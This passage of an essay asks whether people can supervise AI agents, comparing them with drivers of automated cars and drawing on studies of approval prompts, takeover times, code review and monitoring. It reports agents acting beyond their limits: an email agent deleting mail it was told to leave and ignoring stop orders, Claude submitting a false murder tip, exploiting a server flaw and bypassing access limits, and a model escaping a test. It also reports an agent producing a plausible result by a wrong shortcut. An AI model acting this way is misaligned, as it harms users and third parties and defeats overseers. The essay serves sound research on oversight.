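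A firmer test would give different supervisors systems of different quality, as Dell'Acqua did in an earlier experiment, *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In it, 181 professional recruiters each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whether each candidate was good enough at maths to interview. The applications came from a survey that had tested people's maths, so each decision had a right answer. Some recruiters worked alone. Others got recommendations from one of three tools, which were right about 75%, about 85% or 100% of the time, and were told roughly how accurate their tool was. The main results cover the last 32 applications and exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

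| Recruiter's help | Followed the advice | Correct decisions | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | n/a | 72.3% | 20.2 |
| Tool right 75% of the time | 53% | 75.4% | 30.2 |
| Tool right 85% of the time | 74% | 74.4% | 18.8 |
| Tool always right | 85% | 84.8% | 18.8 |

(For recruiters with a tool, the last two columns add its estimated effect to the average for recruiters without one.)

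Recruiters with the 85% tool followed it more and spent 11 fewer seconds on each application than those with the 75% tool. People do seem to put in less effort when they know the system is better. But recruiters with the 85% tool spent about as long as those with no tool, so the gap could equally be described as the weaker tool making people more attentive.

There is little evidence for the popular claim that better AI led to worse decisions. The difference between 75.4% and 74.4% accuracy is well within chance (p = 0.52). Dell'Acqua's main finding uses a score that also counts the recruiters' confidence, and the difference on that score is borderline. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, doubts that this finding would replicate, although he is more optimistic about the results on time and effort. He also notes that the instructions praised the two tools in different words, so the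 recruiters may not have been reacting to the tools' accuracy figures. The better tool would have scored 85% by itself, but the recruiters overrode it about a quarter of the time and brought the result down to 74%, which suggests that the task did not need more intervention.

### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

A user who switches off approval prompts may still be watching. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with around 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Counting a turn as the agent's work from the user's instruction until it stops, the interruption rate rose with experience from about 5% of turns to about 9%.

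Anthropic sees this as a change in how users supervise. New users approve each action and so rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The company suggests that experienced users may also be better at judging when to intervene. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* similarly concludes that oversight changes form but does not disappear.

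The other reading is that experienced users have lost control of the details and interrupt mostly for reasons other than catching mistakes. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without interrupting. This is weak evidence, because most turns presumably need no intervention. The reasons for interrupting are better evidence. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions, and the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In other cases the user already had enough help, wanted to take the next step personally, or had changed the requirements. Some of the corrections must have stopped real mistakes, but users usually interrupt to steer the work.

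The rise from 5% to 9% doesn't require anyone to have become more watchful, either. Suppose people interrupt 1% of turns when they approve each action and 21% when they don't, however experienced they are. With a fifth of sessions on auto-approval, and similar numbers of turns in each kind of session, the overall rate is

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 21% = 5%

With two fifths of sessions on auto-approval, it is

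0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 21% = 9%

In this invented case, people interrupt more only because they have given up the other way of stopping the agent. That would fit Anthropic's idea that their method has changed, but not the idea that their instincts have improved. Publishing the interruption rate separately for the two kinds of session would show which idea is right.

Anthropic itself suggests other explanations. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more input, and the default settings at the time steered newcomers towards approving each action. The heaviest users are also unusual. The auto-approval data cover only accounts opened after mid-September 2025, and Anthropic published in February 2026, so anyone with 750 sessions had averaged around five a day.

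To tell whether people are actively monitoring an agent or have lost control of it, researchers have to find out whether they interrupt it when it is about to do harm. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, propose several ways to measure how well oversight is working. It would be a bad sign if review times fell while the approval rate held steady, or if supervisors didn't ask for more information when the stakes rose. The most direct method is to plant known errors and count how many the supervisor catches. If experienced users are monitoring, those with the prompts off should stop planted dangerous commands before they take effect at least as often as newcomers stop them at a prompt. Judging by Anthropic's experiment, that standard is low. Mitchell and colleagues add that such measurements are a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could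 use them for other purposes.

There is a little evidence of this kind for live monitoring. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), participants watched an agent use websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. In 14 of 16 tasks, people were less likely to fall for the trick when they were supervising the agent, often because they ended the task as soon as it did something they didn't expect. But they followed the agent's path and noticed less of the page around it. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions on the screen, and often missing an action because the screen changed so fast. Participants also had nothing else to do during the study, whereas one of the AI users Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

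### Does supervising wear away skill?

Bainbridge's operators lost both the habit of watching the plant and the ability to run it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that something similar is happening to people who oversee agents: "oversight degrades the overseer". When an agent does the work, the person has fewer chances to look for evidence, question a result or build knowledge of the subject. Their judgement weakens from lack of use, and they rely on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that code is correct because it passes its tests.

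Mitchell and colleagues add a risk that Bainbridge did not have to consider, though they do not claim to have observed it. Developers often train models on human feedback. If tired overseers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next overseer's job harder.

They discuss the obvious objection that people will adapt. Users learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete, so today's lapses may be temporary. They reply first that the comparison fails, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent carries out a plan with many steps and the person is expected to authorise them along the way. They also cite a growing number of people who report losing concentration or skill, and brain recordings of people using language models. Finally, they argue that agents are improving faster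 than people can adjust, and that some improvements, such as better reasoning, make certain errors more common.

The first reply gives a reason why adapting would be hard, but no evidence that people fail to adapt. The brain recordings come from people writing essays, which is very different from supervising an agent, and self-reports can't show whether people catch fewer errors than before.

The results of Dissanayake and colleagues bear on the objection more directly, but they are mixed. Participants with more experience of AI agents caught no more silent errors than those with less, so heavy use had not taught them to supervise. But participants fixed 10 of 36 silent errors in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second, after the researchers had shown them how their first solutions turned out. Practice with the set-up may explain part of the improvement, but people do seem able to adapt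 when they find out what they missed. Developers may never get that feedback if a command they approve does damage that isn't obvious.

The best-known controlled study of programmers' skills is about learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers to learn Trio, a Python library none of them had used. Participants had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, and half of them could use a chat assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, against 67% for the others, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The assistant did not make people significantly faster.

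The gap was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can tell that code is wrong and why, a skill supervisors especially need. Shen and Tamkin think the gap was widest there because people without the assistant ran into more errors and had to solve them.

Quiz scores varied widely with how people used the assistant. The four who had it write everything finished fastest and averaged 39%. The seven who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65%, and two who generated code and then asked about it averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so those who wanted to learn may have chosen the methods that went with higher scores.

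The study is only suggestive about agents, because its participants used a chat assistant. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with agents, since the user no longer has to work out what to ask. The study also measured whether people gained a skill, while Bainbridge worried about experts losing one. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls failing to gain a skill "never-skilling" and losing one "deskilling". There is little evidence of deskilling among people who supervise agents beyond remarks like that of another of Dissanayake and colleagues' interviewees, who felt their coding was "getting rusty".

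Other learning experiments disagree with one another. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a 211-participant experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which access to an assistant raised scores on a later unaided test by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week. In another set of trials, with 1,222 participants in total, AI help improved people's work while they had it but harmed their later work without it. The results are easier to reconcile when split by how people used the help. Those who asked for explanations gained, while the harm fell mainly on those who asked for finished solutions, which is much closer to handing a task to an agent.

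A lack of skill probably does the most harm when something has gone wrong. In Anthropic's 400,000 sessions, Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. When sessions ran into trouble, such as errors or failed tests, 15% of experts' sessions ended in verified success, compared with 4% of novices' sessions. Novices gave up without any code in 19% of these troubled sessions, and the other groups did so in 5% to 7%. The ratings are not fully independent of the outcome, because Claude based them partly on whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user. Across all sessions, most of the benefit of knowing more came between the novice and intermediate levels. An expert whose skills fade a little may therefore still supervise well enough, and the larger risk is with people who start out supervising and never learn enough to understand what the agent is doing.

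## Does a supervisor of software get more time to step in than a driver does?

The trap's third condition is that the supervisor has too little time to step in when an error occurs. Researchers have often measured how long drivers need to take over from a car. Few such measurements exist for software agents, but the way each kind of supervision works limits the time a person has.

### How long drivers need

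Takeover time is the time a person needs to resume control after a system asks for help or fails. In *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time was measured from the car's request to take over, or a critical event on the road, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button. The mean was 2.72 seconds. A car at 70 mph covers about 85 metres in that time.

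Average takeover times ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across conditions, partly because people take longer when they have more time. The slowest average came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. Using a handheld device added 1.33 seconds, and drivers were about a second faster the second time they had to take over.

Crashes depend more on the slowest drivers than on the average one, and the averages leave out anyone who never reacted. In *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied non-urgent takeovers and found that drivers busy with a second task responded more slowly and less predictably. Their 26 drivers, in a simulator at 70 mph, took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, according to Eureka's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. The car would have covered half a mile during the slowest response. Those drivers had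 no reason to hurry, so the range doesn't show how they would react to a stopped lorry, but its width shows why an average is a poor basis for a warning period.

Drivers also regain control of the car faster than they regain awareness of the traffic. A driver can grab the wheel before knowing whether the next lane is free, and researchers measuring takeover time count that as a success. Zhang and colleagues point to studies in which drivers with little time reacted fast but dangerously, by braking or steering too hard. According to one earlier review they summarise, a fully distracted driver needs at least seven seconds to take over successfully. According to another, ten seconds is adequate. Both figures are well over twice the average takeover time. Drivers presumably need much of the extra time to look around and decide what to do.

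The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) also sets a ten-second minimum, for cars that keep their lane without the driver's input and prompt the driver to take over when necessary. The car must keep driving after the prompt and escalate the warning within four seconds. If the driver still hasn't responded, the car brings itself to a stop, but it must wait at least ten seconds after the prompt before it starts to do so. Stopping from the maximum speed of 130 km/h then takes about nine more seconds at the regulation's gentle target braking rate.

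The ten seconds are therefore the minimum time the car must wait for the driver before it begins to stop on its own, so a driver who responds slowly won't necessarily crash. After a severe failure, the car may begin to stop immediately. The regulation also requires the car to brake or swerve on its own if a collision is imminent.

A Level 2 driver has no such guarantee. The car may not detect a hazard, and so may never issue a request to take over. The driver then has only the time between when the hazard becomes visible and when the car reaches it.

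### How long agents leave

The time available to someone supervising an agent depends mostly on the arrangement.

| Supervision | Time starts when | Time ends when | Time available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2 car | a hazard becomes visible | the car reaches it | usually seconds |
| Car under Regulation 157 | the car asks the driver to take over | the car begins to stop itself | at least 10 seconds, except in a severe failure |
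| Agent, approval before action | the prompt appears | the person answers | unlimited |
| Agent, live monitoring | the first sign of trouble appears | the action takes effect | from nothing to minutes |
| Agent, review afterwards | the agent finishes | someone releases the work or relies on it | often hours, but none for effects during the run |

When an agent needs approval before it acts, its supervisor can look up an unfamiliar option, ask a colleague or take a break before answering. Agents also stop on their own to ask questions. These are software's closest equivalent to a car's takeover request, and they can wait too. Anthropic found that Claude Code stops to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it, and that it asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But the company acknowledges that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments,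 and an agent that has misunderstood its instructions may not detect any need to ask.

People supervising software often don't use the extra time they have. Anthropic's testers approved most of the planted dangerous commands even though the prompts had no time limit, so their mistakes didn't come from having only two or three seconds to react, as a driver might. The unlimited time also applies only to the action in the prompt. Once a person approves a script, everything inside it runs at the computer's speed.

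An agent that has to wait for approval can lose hours of working time. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes an overnight agent at Nuro that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three pull requests. If it had needed approval for a command at 10:05 p.m., it would have spent the night waiting.

A supervisor who monitors an agent live can step in only between the first visible sign of trouble and its effect. Sometimes there is plenty of time. An agent might announce that it is going to reorganise a folder, then spend a minute reading files before it moves any. But when an agent runs a deletion command without asking, the command may appear on the screen just as it starts, and it can delete a database in seconds. Even a supervisor who reacts as fast as the average driver may be too late.

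How long an agent works without stopping affects whether anybody is still watching when a sign of trouble appears. In Anthropic's data from February 2026, the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January, then declined somewhat. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which uses separate data and measures sessions rather than turns, found a similar spread: the median was one minute and the 99.9th percentile was 94 minutes.

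Someone who looks away for a minute during a typical turn will come back to find it finished, and will have switched from live monitoring to reviewing afterwards, probably without meaning to. Long turns cause a different problem, because a 45-minute turn, 60 times the median length, exceeds the half hour for which Bainbridge thought people could watch a quiet display. Such turns are rare, but someone with 100 turns a day would still get one about every ten days.

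A long turn doesn't give the supervisor more time to prevent a particular error. If the agent deletes the wrong folder three seconds in, the supervisor can't use the remaining 45 minutes to prevent the deletion, but may be able to stop further damage.

These figures also come from a period when Claude Code asked for approval by default. Vorwerck reports that with auto mode, Claude works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, usually runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when needed. If someone with perfect concentration can follow only one of four sessions at a time, and trouble is equally likely in each, then three times out of four it will start in a session they aren't watching.

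A supervisor who reviews an agent's work afterwards has until someone merges the code, publishes the report or makes a decision based on it. The reviewer of an overnight pull request can usually spend the whole morning on it. Reviewers lose that time if the agent has permission to release its own work. Reviewing afterwards also can't prevent effects during the run, such as an email sent at 2 a.m.

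### An agent that kept deleting email

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, saw an agent clearing out her inbox and couldn't stop it from her phone. Her post about it had close to 10 million views by early March (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*).

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that Yue ran on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, she asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. It started clearing the inbox anyway. She twice ordered it to stop, in different words, but it carried on until she ran to the Mac mini and shut down the processes there.

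Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue's explanation. The workflow had worked well for weeks on a small test inbox, which made her overconfident. Her real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, in which an agent running out of space for its conversation replaces the earlier parts with a summary. Compaction lost her instruction to wait. LatestLY's *OpenClaw Error* reports instead that the agent later wrote that it had remembered the rule and broken it. A language model's account of why it did something is weak evidence, so Yue's explanation seems more likely, though she wasn't certain of every detail.

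The story rests on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and PC Gamer's *I had to run to my Mac mini* acknowledges that it might not be real. The damage may also have been smaller than the headlines suggest. The agent wrote that it had "bulk-trashed and archived hundreds of emails", and people can usually recover emails from either place. A single case can't show how often this happens, but it does show how a supervisor can notice an error and still have too little time to step in.

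Yue thought the agent needed her approval before it acted, but "confirm before acting" was only a sentence in the conversation. A permission prompt is part of the program that runs the agent, and it holds a command back even if the model is no longer following its instructions. Without one, Yue was doing live monitoring from the wrong device, so her takeover time included the run to the computer.

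She might have stopped the agent sooner if she had known the right word. OpenClaw apparently aborts its work when it receives a message containing only the word "stop", but she used other wording, such as "do not do that". Drivers don't have this problem, because the brake pedal is in the same place in every car. Most drivers have also braked thousands of times, while many people who use agents have probably never practised an emergency stop.

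### The extra time comes from the prompt

Supervisors get extra time when the system has to wait for their approval, and some cars can wait too, so software does not in itself give supervisors more time than cars do. If a car asks before it overtakes, the driver can take as long as they like to answer, since the car can stay in its lane. ETSC's *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules opens door to risky*, from a European road-safety group, criticises updated UN rules that let assisted cars overtake without the driver's confirmation. On motorways, drivers may also have their hands off the wheel. Removing the confirmation is much like switching off an agent's permission prompts, because the person no longer decides beforehand and has to notice a bad action while it is happening.

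Waiting is far easier for software than for a car, which is the best reason to think that agents can avoid the trap. A car at 70 mph can't pause while its driver thinks about the lorry ahead, so drivers could never approve every action. Most agents can pause at almost any step and lose nothing but time. An exception is an agent repairing a website that is already down. Pausing only helps, though, if the supervisor has left it turned on.

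Without approval prompts, the supervisor of an agent may have less time to step in than a driver. Drivers can often see a hazard coming, as they could have in many of the Tesla crashes that NHTSA investigated, but a harmful command may come without warning. When users move to auto-approval, they give up unlimited time to decide and rely instead on whatever warning the agent happens to give.

People seem to be less involved in an agent's work when the task is difficult, which is where mistakes may be hardest to spot in passing. In Anthropic's data on agents that its customers build, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

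Some users keep the prompts for the actions that worry them most. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he checks every tool call by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure, the live systems customers depend on. Evan Magnussen of Garner Health set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers for an article promoting auto mode, so they may be more careful than most. They can take as long as they need to check a few risky actions and don't have to approve hundreds of harmless ones, but they have to know in advance which actions are risky. Yue knew that deleting email was risky and had asked to confirm it first, but nothing outside the model enforced her request.

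## Does reviewing an agent's work afterwards catch what live supervision misses?

In principle, reviewing afterwards removes most of what makes supervising a car hard. Unlike a driver approaching a stopped lorry, reviewers can start when they choose, stop when they get tired, run tests, try the program out, or ask a colleague who knows that part of the code better. They also see the whole change at once, whereas someone at a permission prompt sees a single command.

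The catch rate then depends on whether anybody reviews the work and on what they find when they do. Let r be the share of serious errors that sit in work somebody reviews, and d the share of those that the reviewer finds. The catch rate is

c = r × d

so even a perfect reviewer who gets to only a fifth of the faulty work catches only a fifth of the errors. Researchers know a fair amount about r and very little about d.

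### How much agent-written code people review

Much of the evidence comes from AIDev, a collection of pull requests that five coding agents submitted on the code-sharing site GitHub. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) sorted 33,596 of these pull requests, all from popular projects, by who reviewed them.

| Recorded review | Pull requests | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,621 | 61.4% |
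| By AI agents only | 7,625 | 22.7% |
| By people and agents | 4,034 | 12.0% |
| By people only | 1,316 | 3.9% |

People visibly took part in only about one in six. According to the study, maintainers may inspect a pull request without leaving a comment. Someone who asked an agent for a small fix and watched it work may also see no point in writing a review.

A second study of the same collection suggests much more human involvement. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 11,048 pull requests that projects had either merged or rejected, and found that only 1,249 had no human comments. That would mean people were involved in 89% of them. Part of the gap may come from the choice of projects, since this study included only those with at least 500 stars (GitHub's measure of popularity). It also counted any human comment as a sign of human review. But *Who Pays the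 Review Cost?* (2026) cites evidence that people who take part are often steering the agent, not independently reviewing its code, so a comment like "please update the documentation too" doesn't show that anyone checked the code.

If errors are spread evenly across pull requests, r could be anywhere from about a sixth to nearly nine tenths. Errors probably aren't spread evenly, and reviewers presumably look harder at changes that seem risky.

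Reviewers rely on tests to judge the rest of an agent's work. If the agent wrote both the code and the test, and nobody read the test, a pass is much weaker evidence than it appears. A hurried reviewer may still be tempted to skip changes to the tests, because a bad test doesn't break the product.

### What reviewers find

Nobody seems to have run a large experiment that involved planting defects in agent-written pull requests and counting how many human reviewers found. The closest substitute is the small experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants fixed 39% of the silent errors. That is nearly three times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers refused at permission prompts. The comparison is loose because the errors were of different kinds and each coding task was short.

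With that 39%, the formula gives a catch rate of about 6% if people review a sixth of the work and about 35% if they review nine tenths of it. I would not rely on either number, and the width of the range is probably the most informative part of the result.

*A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) reports a planted-defect test with a model as the reviewer. In the system it describes, AI agents write code for a shared scientific toolkit. The researchers inserted 65 defects into copies of the toolkit and made 69 control changes with no planted defect. Each modified copy went through an automatic gate and then a review by a second model. The gate stopped 18 of the defects. The reviewing model rejected 46 of the 47 that reached it, and in 44 of those cases its stated reason named the planted defect.

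The controls matter as much as the defects, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every defect but be useless. With different models as the reviewer, detection ranged from 31 to 46 of the 47 defects, and false rejections from none to 40 of the 69 controls. The models that found the most defects also rejected the most sound changes, though many of their objections identified real weaknesses. Human reviewers presumably face the same trade-off, but studies of real pull requests can't show where they fall on it, because nobody knows for certain which of those changes are defective.

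*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) summarises a controlled study in which expert developers worked from AI-written reviews. The reviews redirected the experts' attention, and they found more minor issues but no additional serious ones. They didn't save time or feel more confident either.

Projects' decisions on real pull requests are much better documented. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* covers 11,048 pull requests, of which projects rejected 4,274, or 39%. Reviewers at this stage are clearly far more willing to say no than Claude Code users, who refuse 3% of permission prompts. But a rejection doesn't necessarily mean that a reviewer caught a mistake. A project may turn down working code because it doesn't want the feature or has already fixed the problem another way.

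*Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites work by Hindi and colleagues, who found that the main problem in rejected pull requests with review comments was code that didn't work properly. Most rejected pull requests, however, closed without any comment on a specific line, so the reasons for rejection are often invisible. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues analysed 40,214 pull requests by people and agents and found that the submitter's attributes dominated the outcome. Reviewers may be using a submitter's track record as a shortcut. This is often reasonable, since good contributors send good code, but it offers little protection against the rare bad change from a trusted source.

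*Reviewing Beyond the Change* also summarises an analysis by Destefanis and colleagues, which found that projects were less likely to merge an agent's larger pull requests and that reviewing them involved more friction. This held for every agent they studied. Reviewers may find more faults in large changes, or they may decline to read them. If a maintainer closes a 2,000-line pull request because it is too long to check, any errors in it stay out of the project, but nobody learns whether there were any. The finding also doesn't show how many errors get through in the large changes that projects do merge, where we would most expect a tired reviewer to miss something.

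These studies also don't measure how long people spend reading. The nearest figure is from *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), which covers 278,790 review conversations. Reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds of discussion on AI-generated code than on human-written code. This could mean that the code was worse, that reviewers were more careful, or that people ask for more changes when an agent will make them in minutes. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) relies on an experiment in computational pathology for evidence on the effect of hurrying, and acknowledges that this is not software review.

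### Three kinds of oversight in a fly laboratory

Code review on GitHub mostly records outcomes, while fieldwork can show what a reviewer has to do to find a particular mistake. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) reports on a computational biology laboratory that tests whether agents such as Claude Code and Codex can do ordinary research tasks in a way that scientists would accept.

In one task, the agent had to use video of fruit flies to compare how fast they moved with a small light on and with it off. The correct method is to calculate averages for each fly, then average those across the group. The agent produced a tidy file whose values fell within the benchmark's tolerance, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded.

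When they traced how the agent had reached its result, they found that it had not calculated averages for each fly. Instead, it had used one fly with plenty of tracking data to represent all the others. By luck, that fly moved at close to the average speed, so the result was "numerically right but methodologically wrong". The same approach could give a badly wrong answer on another set of flies if the chosen one were unusually slow.

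Whether a later review caught this error depended on how the reviewer checked the work. A reviewer who compared the output with the expected values would have missed it, while one who followed the procedure found it. People who say that somebody will review the work later often mean the first kind of check, which takes much less effort.

The second kind can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe a test in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, was asked which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, and the log ran to 7,230 words. At an ordinary reading speed, checking the one-line answer against the log would take about half an hour. Asking the agent to explain itself is quicker, but Passi and Singh warn that such explanations are often incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

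Their example of live monitoring comes from another task, in which the agent had to label each moment of a fly's walk by whether a leg was on the ground or swinging. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so Ryo, the project's lead researcher, plotted the positions of two leg tips and checked that one line rose as the other fell. If it didn't, he could tell at a glance, without reading any code, that something had gone wrong earlier.

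The graph can't reveal every error, though. Python counts from zero and MATLAB from one, so an agent that passes data between them without adjusting for this shifts every label by one video frame. The code still runs and the curves still alternate, so a person watching the graph would probably notice nothing wrong. Someone who later compared a few labels with the original frames could find the shift, if they thought to look for it.

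This is weaker evidence about live monitoring than it first appears, because the laboratory's team runs agents under set conditions and examines the outputs and logs afterwards instead of watching continuously. The graph therefore shows what a supervisor might look for during a run, but nobody has counted how often looking for it works.

Passi and Singh's third practice is steering, or setting limits and giving guidance before the agent starts. The team argued over how much of the method to put in the prompt. A minimal prompt gave the agent the goal, the data and the form of the output. A maximal prompt added intermediate steps, file conventions and ready-made helper functions. In one small experiment, the agent did "a little worse" with the minimal prompt, but the maximal prompt, contrary to Ryo's expectation, used more computation and so cost more.

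An instruction to calculate averages for each fly first might well have prevented the proxy-fly error, but writing it would have required foreseeing the mistake, and the team had not anticipated the agent's shortcut. Rachel, who supervised the project, worried that a maximal prompt could "smuggle a solution" into the task and make the agent look more capable than it was. For an ordinary user, spelling out every detail takes much of the time that delegating was supposed to save.

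### Errors that give no sign

The proxy fly and the shifted labels are both silent errors. A driver who misjudges a gap usually finds out within seconds, from a horn or a collision. Drivers don't get that feedback for inattention, since most glances at a phone end without incident, but they do get it for most of their serious mistakes. Reviewers can approve a faulty change and never hear of it again. Each silent error they miss looks to them like a correct approval, so they can grow more confident while their catch rate stays low. Dissanayake and colleagues saw improvement after giving people feedback, which suggests that the lack of feedback is part of the problem.

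Researchers can also miss bugs that nobody has noticed. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) compared merged pull requests from agents and from people, and found no meaningful difference in how often they introduced bugs. The rate for agents fell significantly between the second and third quarters of the projects' development. This is good evidence that projects aren't merging obviously worse code. But the study identified faulty changes by tracing later bug fixes back to the changes that caused the bugs, so it left out any bug that hadn't been noticed and fixed.

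*Who Finishes the Job?* (Rahman and Shihab, 2026) reports that developers modify agent-written code less often than human-written code, but that when they do, it is more often to correct the code than to adapt it to new needs. Agents' code may need fewer changes, but people may also be less inclined to revisit code that nobody on the team wrote, in which case its errors would stay hidden for longer.

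A false murder tip shows how long an agent's action can go unnoticed outside a code base. On July 18, 2026, Anthropic was running a test in which its model Claude Haiku 4.5 made up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carried them out. One was a Philadelphia police page asking for information about an unsolved killing. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Claude filled in the form to say that it might have information. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) quotes the text, which described seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page, although there was no such witness.

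Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data, buy anything or "submit anything destructive", but had not ruled out submitting forms. The form worked normally and the police website stored the tip, but a filter marked the notification email as spam and no officer read it. Anthropic found the tip in its own logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. It told the police on October 7, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026), a total delay of 81 days. The police called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic said it had told them as soon as its technical review was complete.

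Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists the tip among several kinds of unintended behaviour. In other cases, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on fetching web pages. Anthropic says all of these had minimal real-world impact. In a related test, Claude was supposed to fill in forms and stop before the last step, but several times it submitted them because it expected another confirmation page.

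Reviewing afterwards caught the Philadelphia tip, which no one had noticed at the time. It could not stop the tip from being sent, and the harm was small mainly because the email went to spam. The name and contact fields were blank, so a detective who read it would have had nobody to call back and no easy way to discover that the witness didn't exist. The police might have spent days on it without ever learning of their mistake, and Anthropic would have had no complaint to alert it.

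The discovery was also partly due to chance. Willison (2026) recounts that Anthropic checked its old logs after OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Anthropic found three similar incidents of its own, the earliest from April. This led it to review less risky tests, where it found the tip.

### One reviewer and many agents

Agents can produce work faster than people can read it. Suppose a team's agents submit ten pull requests a day and its reviewers can check eight properly. After 20 working days, 40 are waiting, and a new one will wait five days for review. Meanwhile, other work builds on changes that may be wrong, which makes any mistakes harder to fix. The team can add reviewers, slow the agents down, read faster or merge some changes unread. The last two have no immediate drawback, and the large share of pull requests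 with no recorded review suggests that many projects merge changes unread.

Direct measurements of such queues, or of the hours people spend managing agents, are hard to find. Some evidence suggests that automated reviewers do not simply shorten the work. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites a study of 4,335 pull requests at one company, in which developers acted on many of an automated reviewer's comments but pull requests took longer to close on average. Zhong and colleagues found that projects adopted only 16.6% of the code suggestions made by AI reviewers, compared with 56.5% of those made by people. Someone still has to read the AI suggestions that a project doesn't adopt. The slower reviews may still be better if some of the comments stop real bugs.

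Agents produce far more logs than people can read. Anthropic's review in July covered 141,006 test runs and found its three incidents in six of them. Someone reading through the runs would have found a bad one about every 23,500 runs on average. This is more monotonous than the control-room monitoring Bainbridge described, and a person would be unlikely to stay alert. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a much larger search, for models that a misconfiguration had connected to the open internet. At one transcript a minute, a full-time reader would need more than 4,000 years to read all 481 million.

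At that scale, software has to do most of the reading, and people have to decide which logs to review first. Anthropic reasonably started with its cybersecurity tests, where a mistake was likely to do the most damage. It left the supposedly low-risk test on random websites until last, and that test's logs contained the false tip.

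## How much of what an agent does can be undone?

The trap's fourth condition is that a missed error cannot be repaired, and this is where software differs most from a car. A programmer can often put a project back the way it was a minute ago, which a driver can't do after a collision. If people can easily reverse most of an agent's mistakes, it matters much less that they fail to catch them.

In the formula for expected harm, e × (1 − c) × h, undoing errors lowers h, the average harm of an error that gets through. Suppose people can reverse nine in ten of the errors they miss, and a reversed error does a tenth of the harm. If the errors would otherwise be equally harmful, the average harm falls to

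0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.19

of what it was. A supervisor would have to catch 81% of the errors to achieve the same reduction, and Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. More than half of the harm that remains in this invented case comes from the one error in ten that nobody can reverse.

### How undo works

Programmers mostly rely on version control, usually Git, to undo an agent's changes. They save a version of the project, called a commit, before the agent starts work. If the agent makes unwanted changes, they restore the files from that commit. They can do this months later, but only for files that Git tracks, and they usually leave out databases, passwords and anything a program generates.

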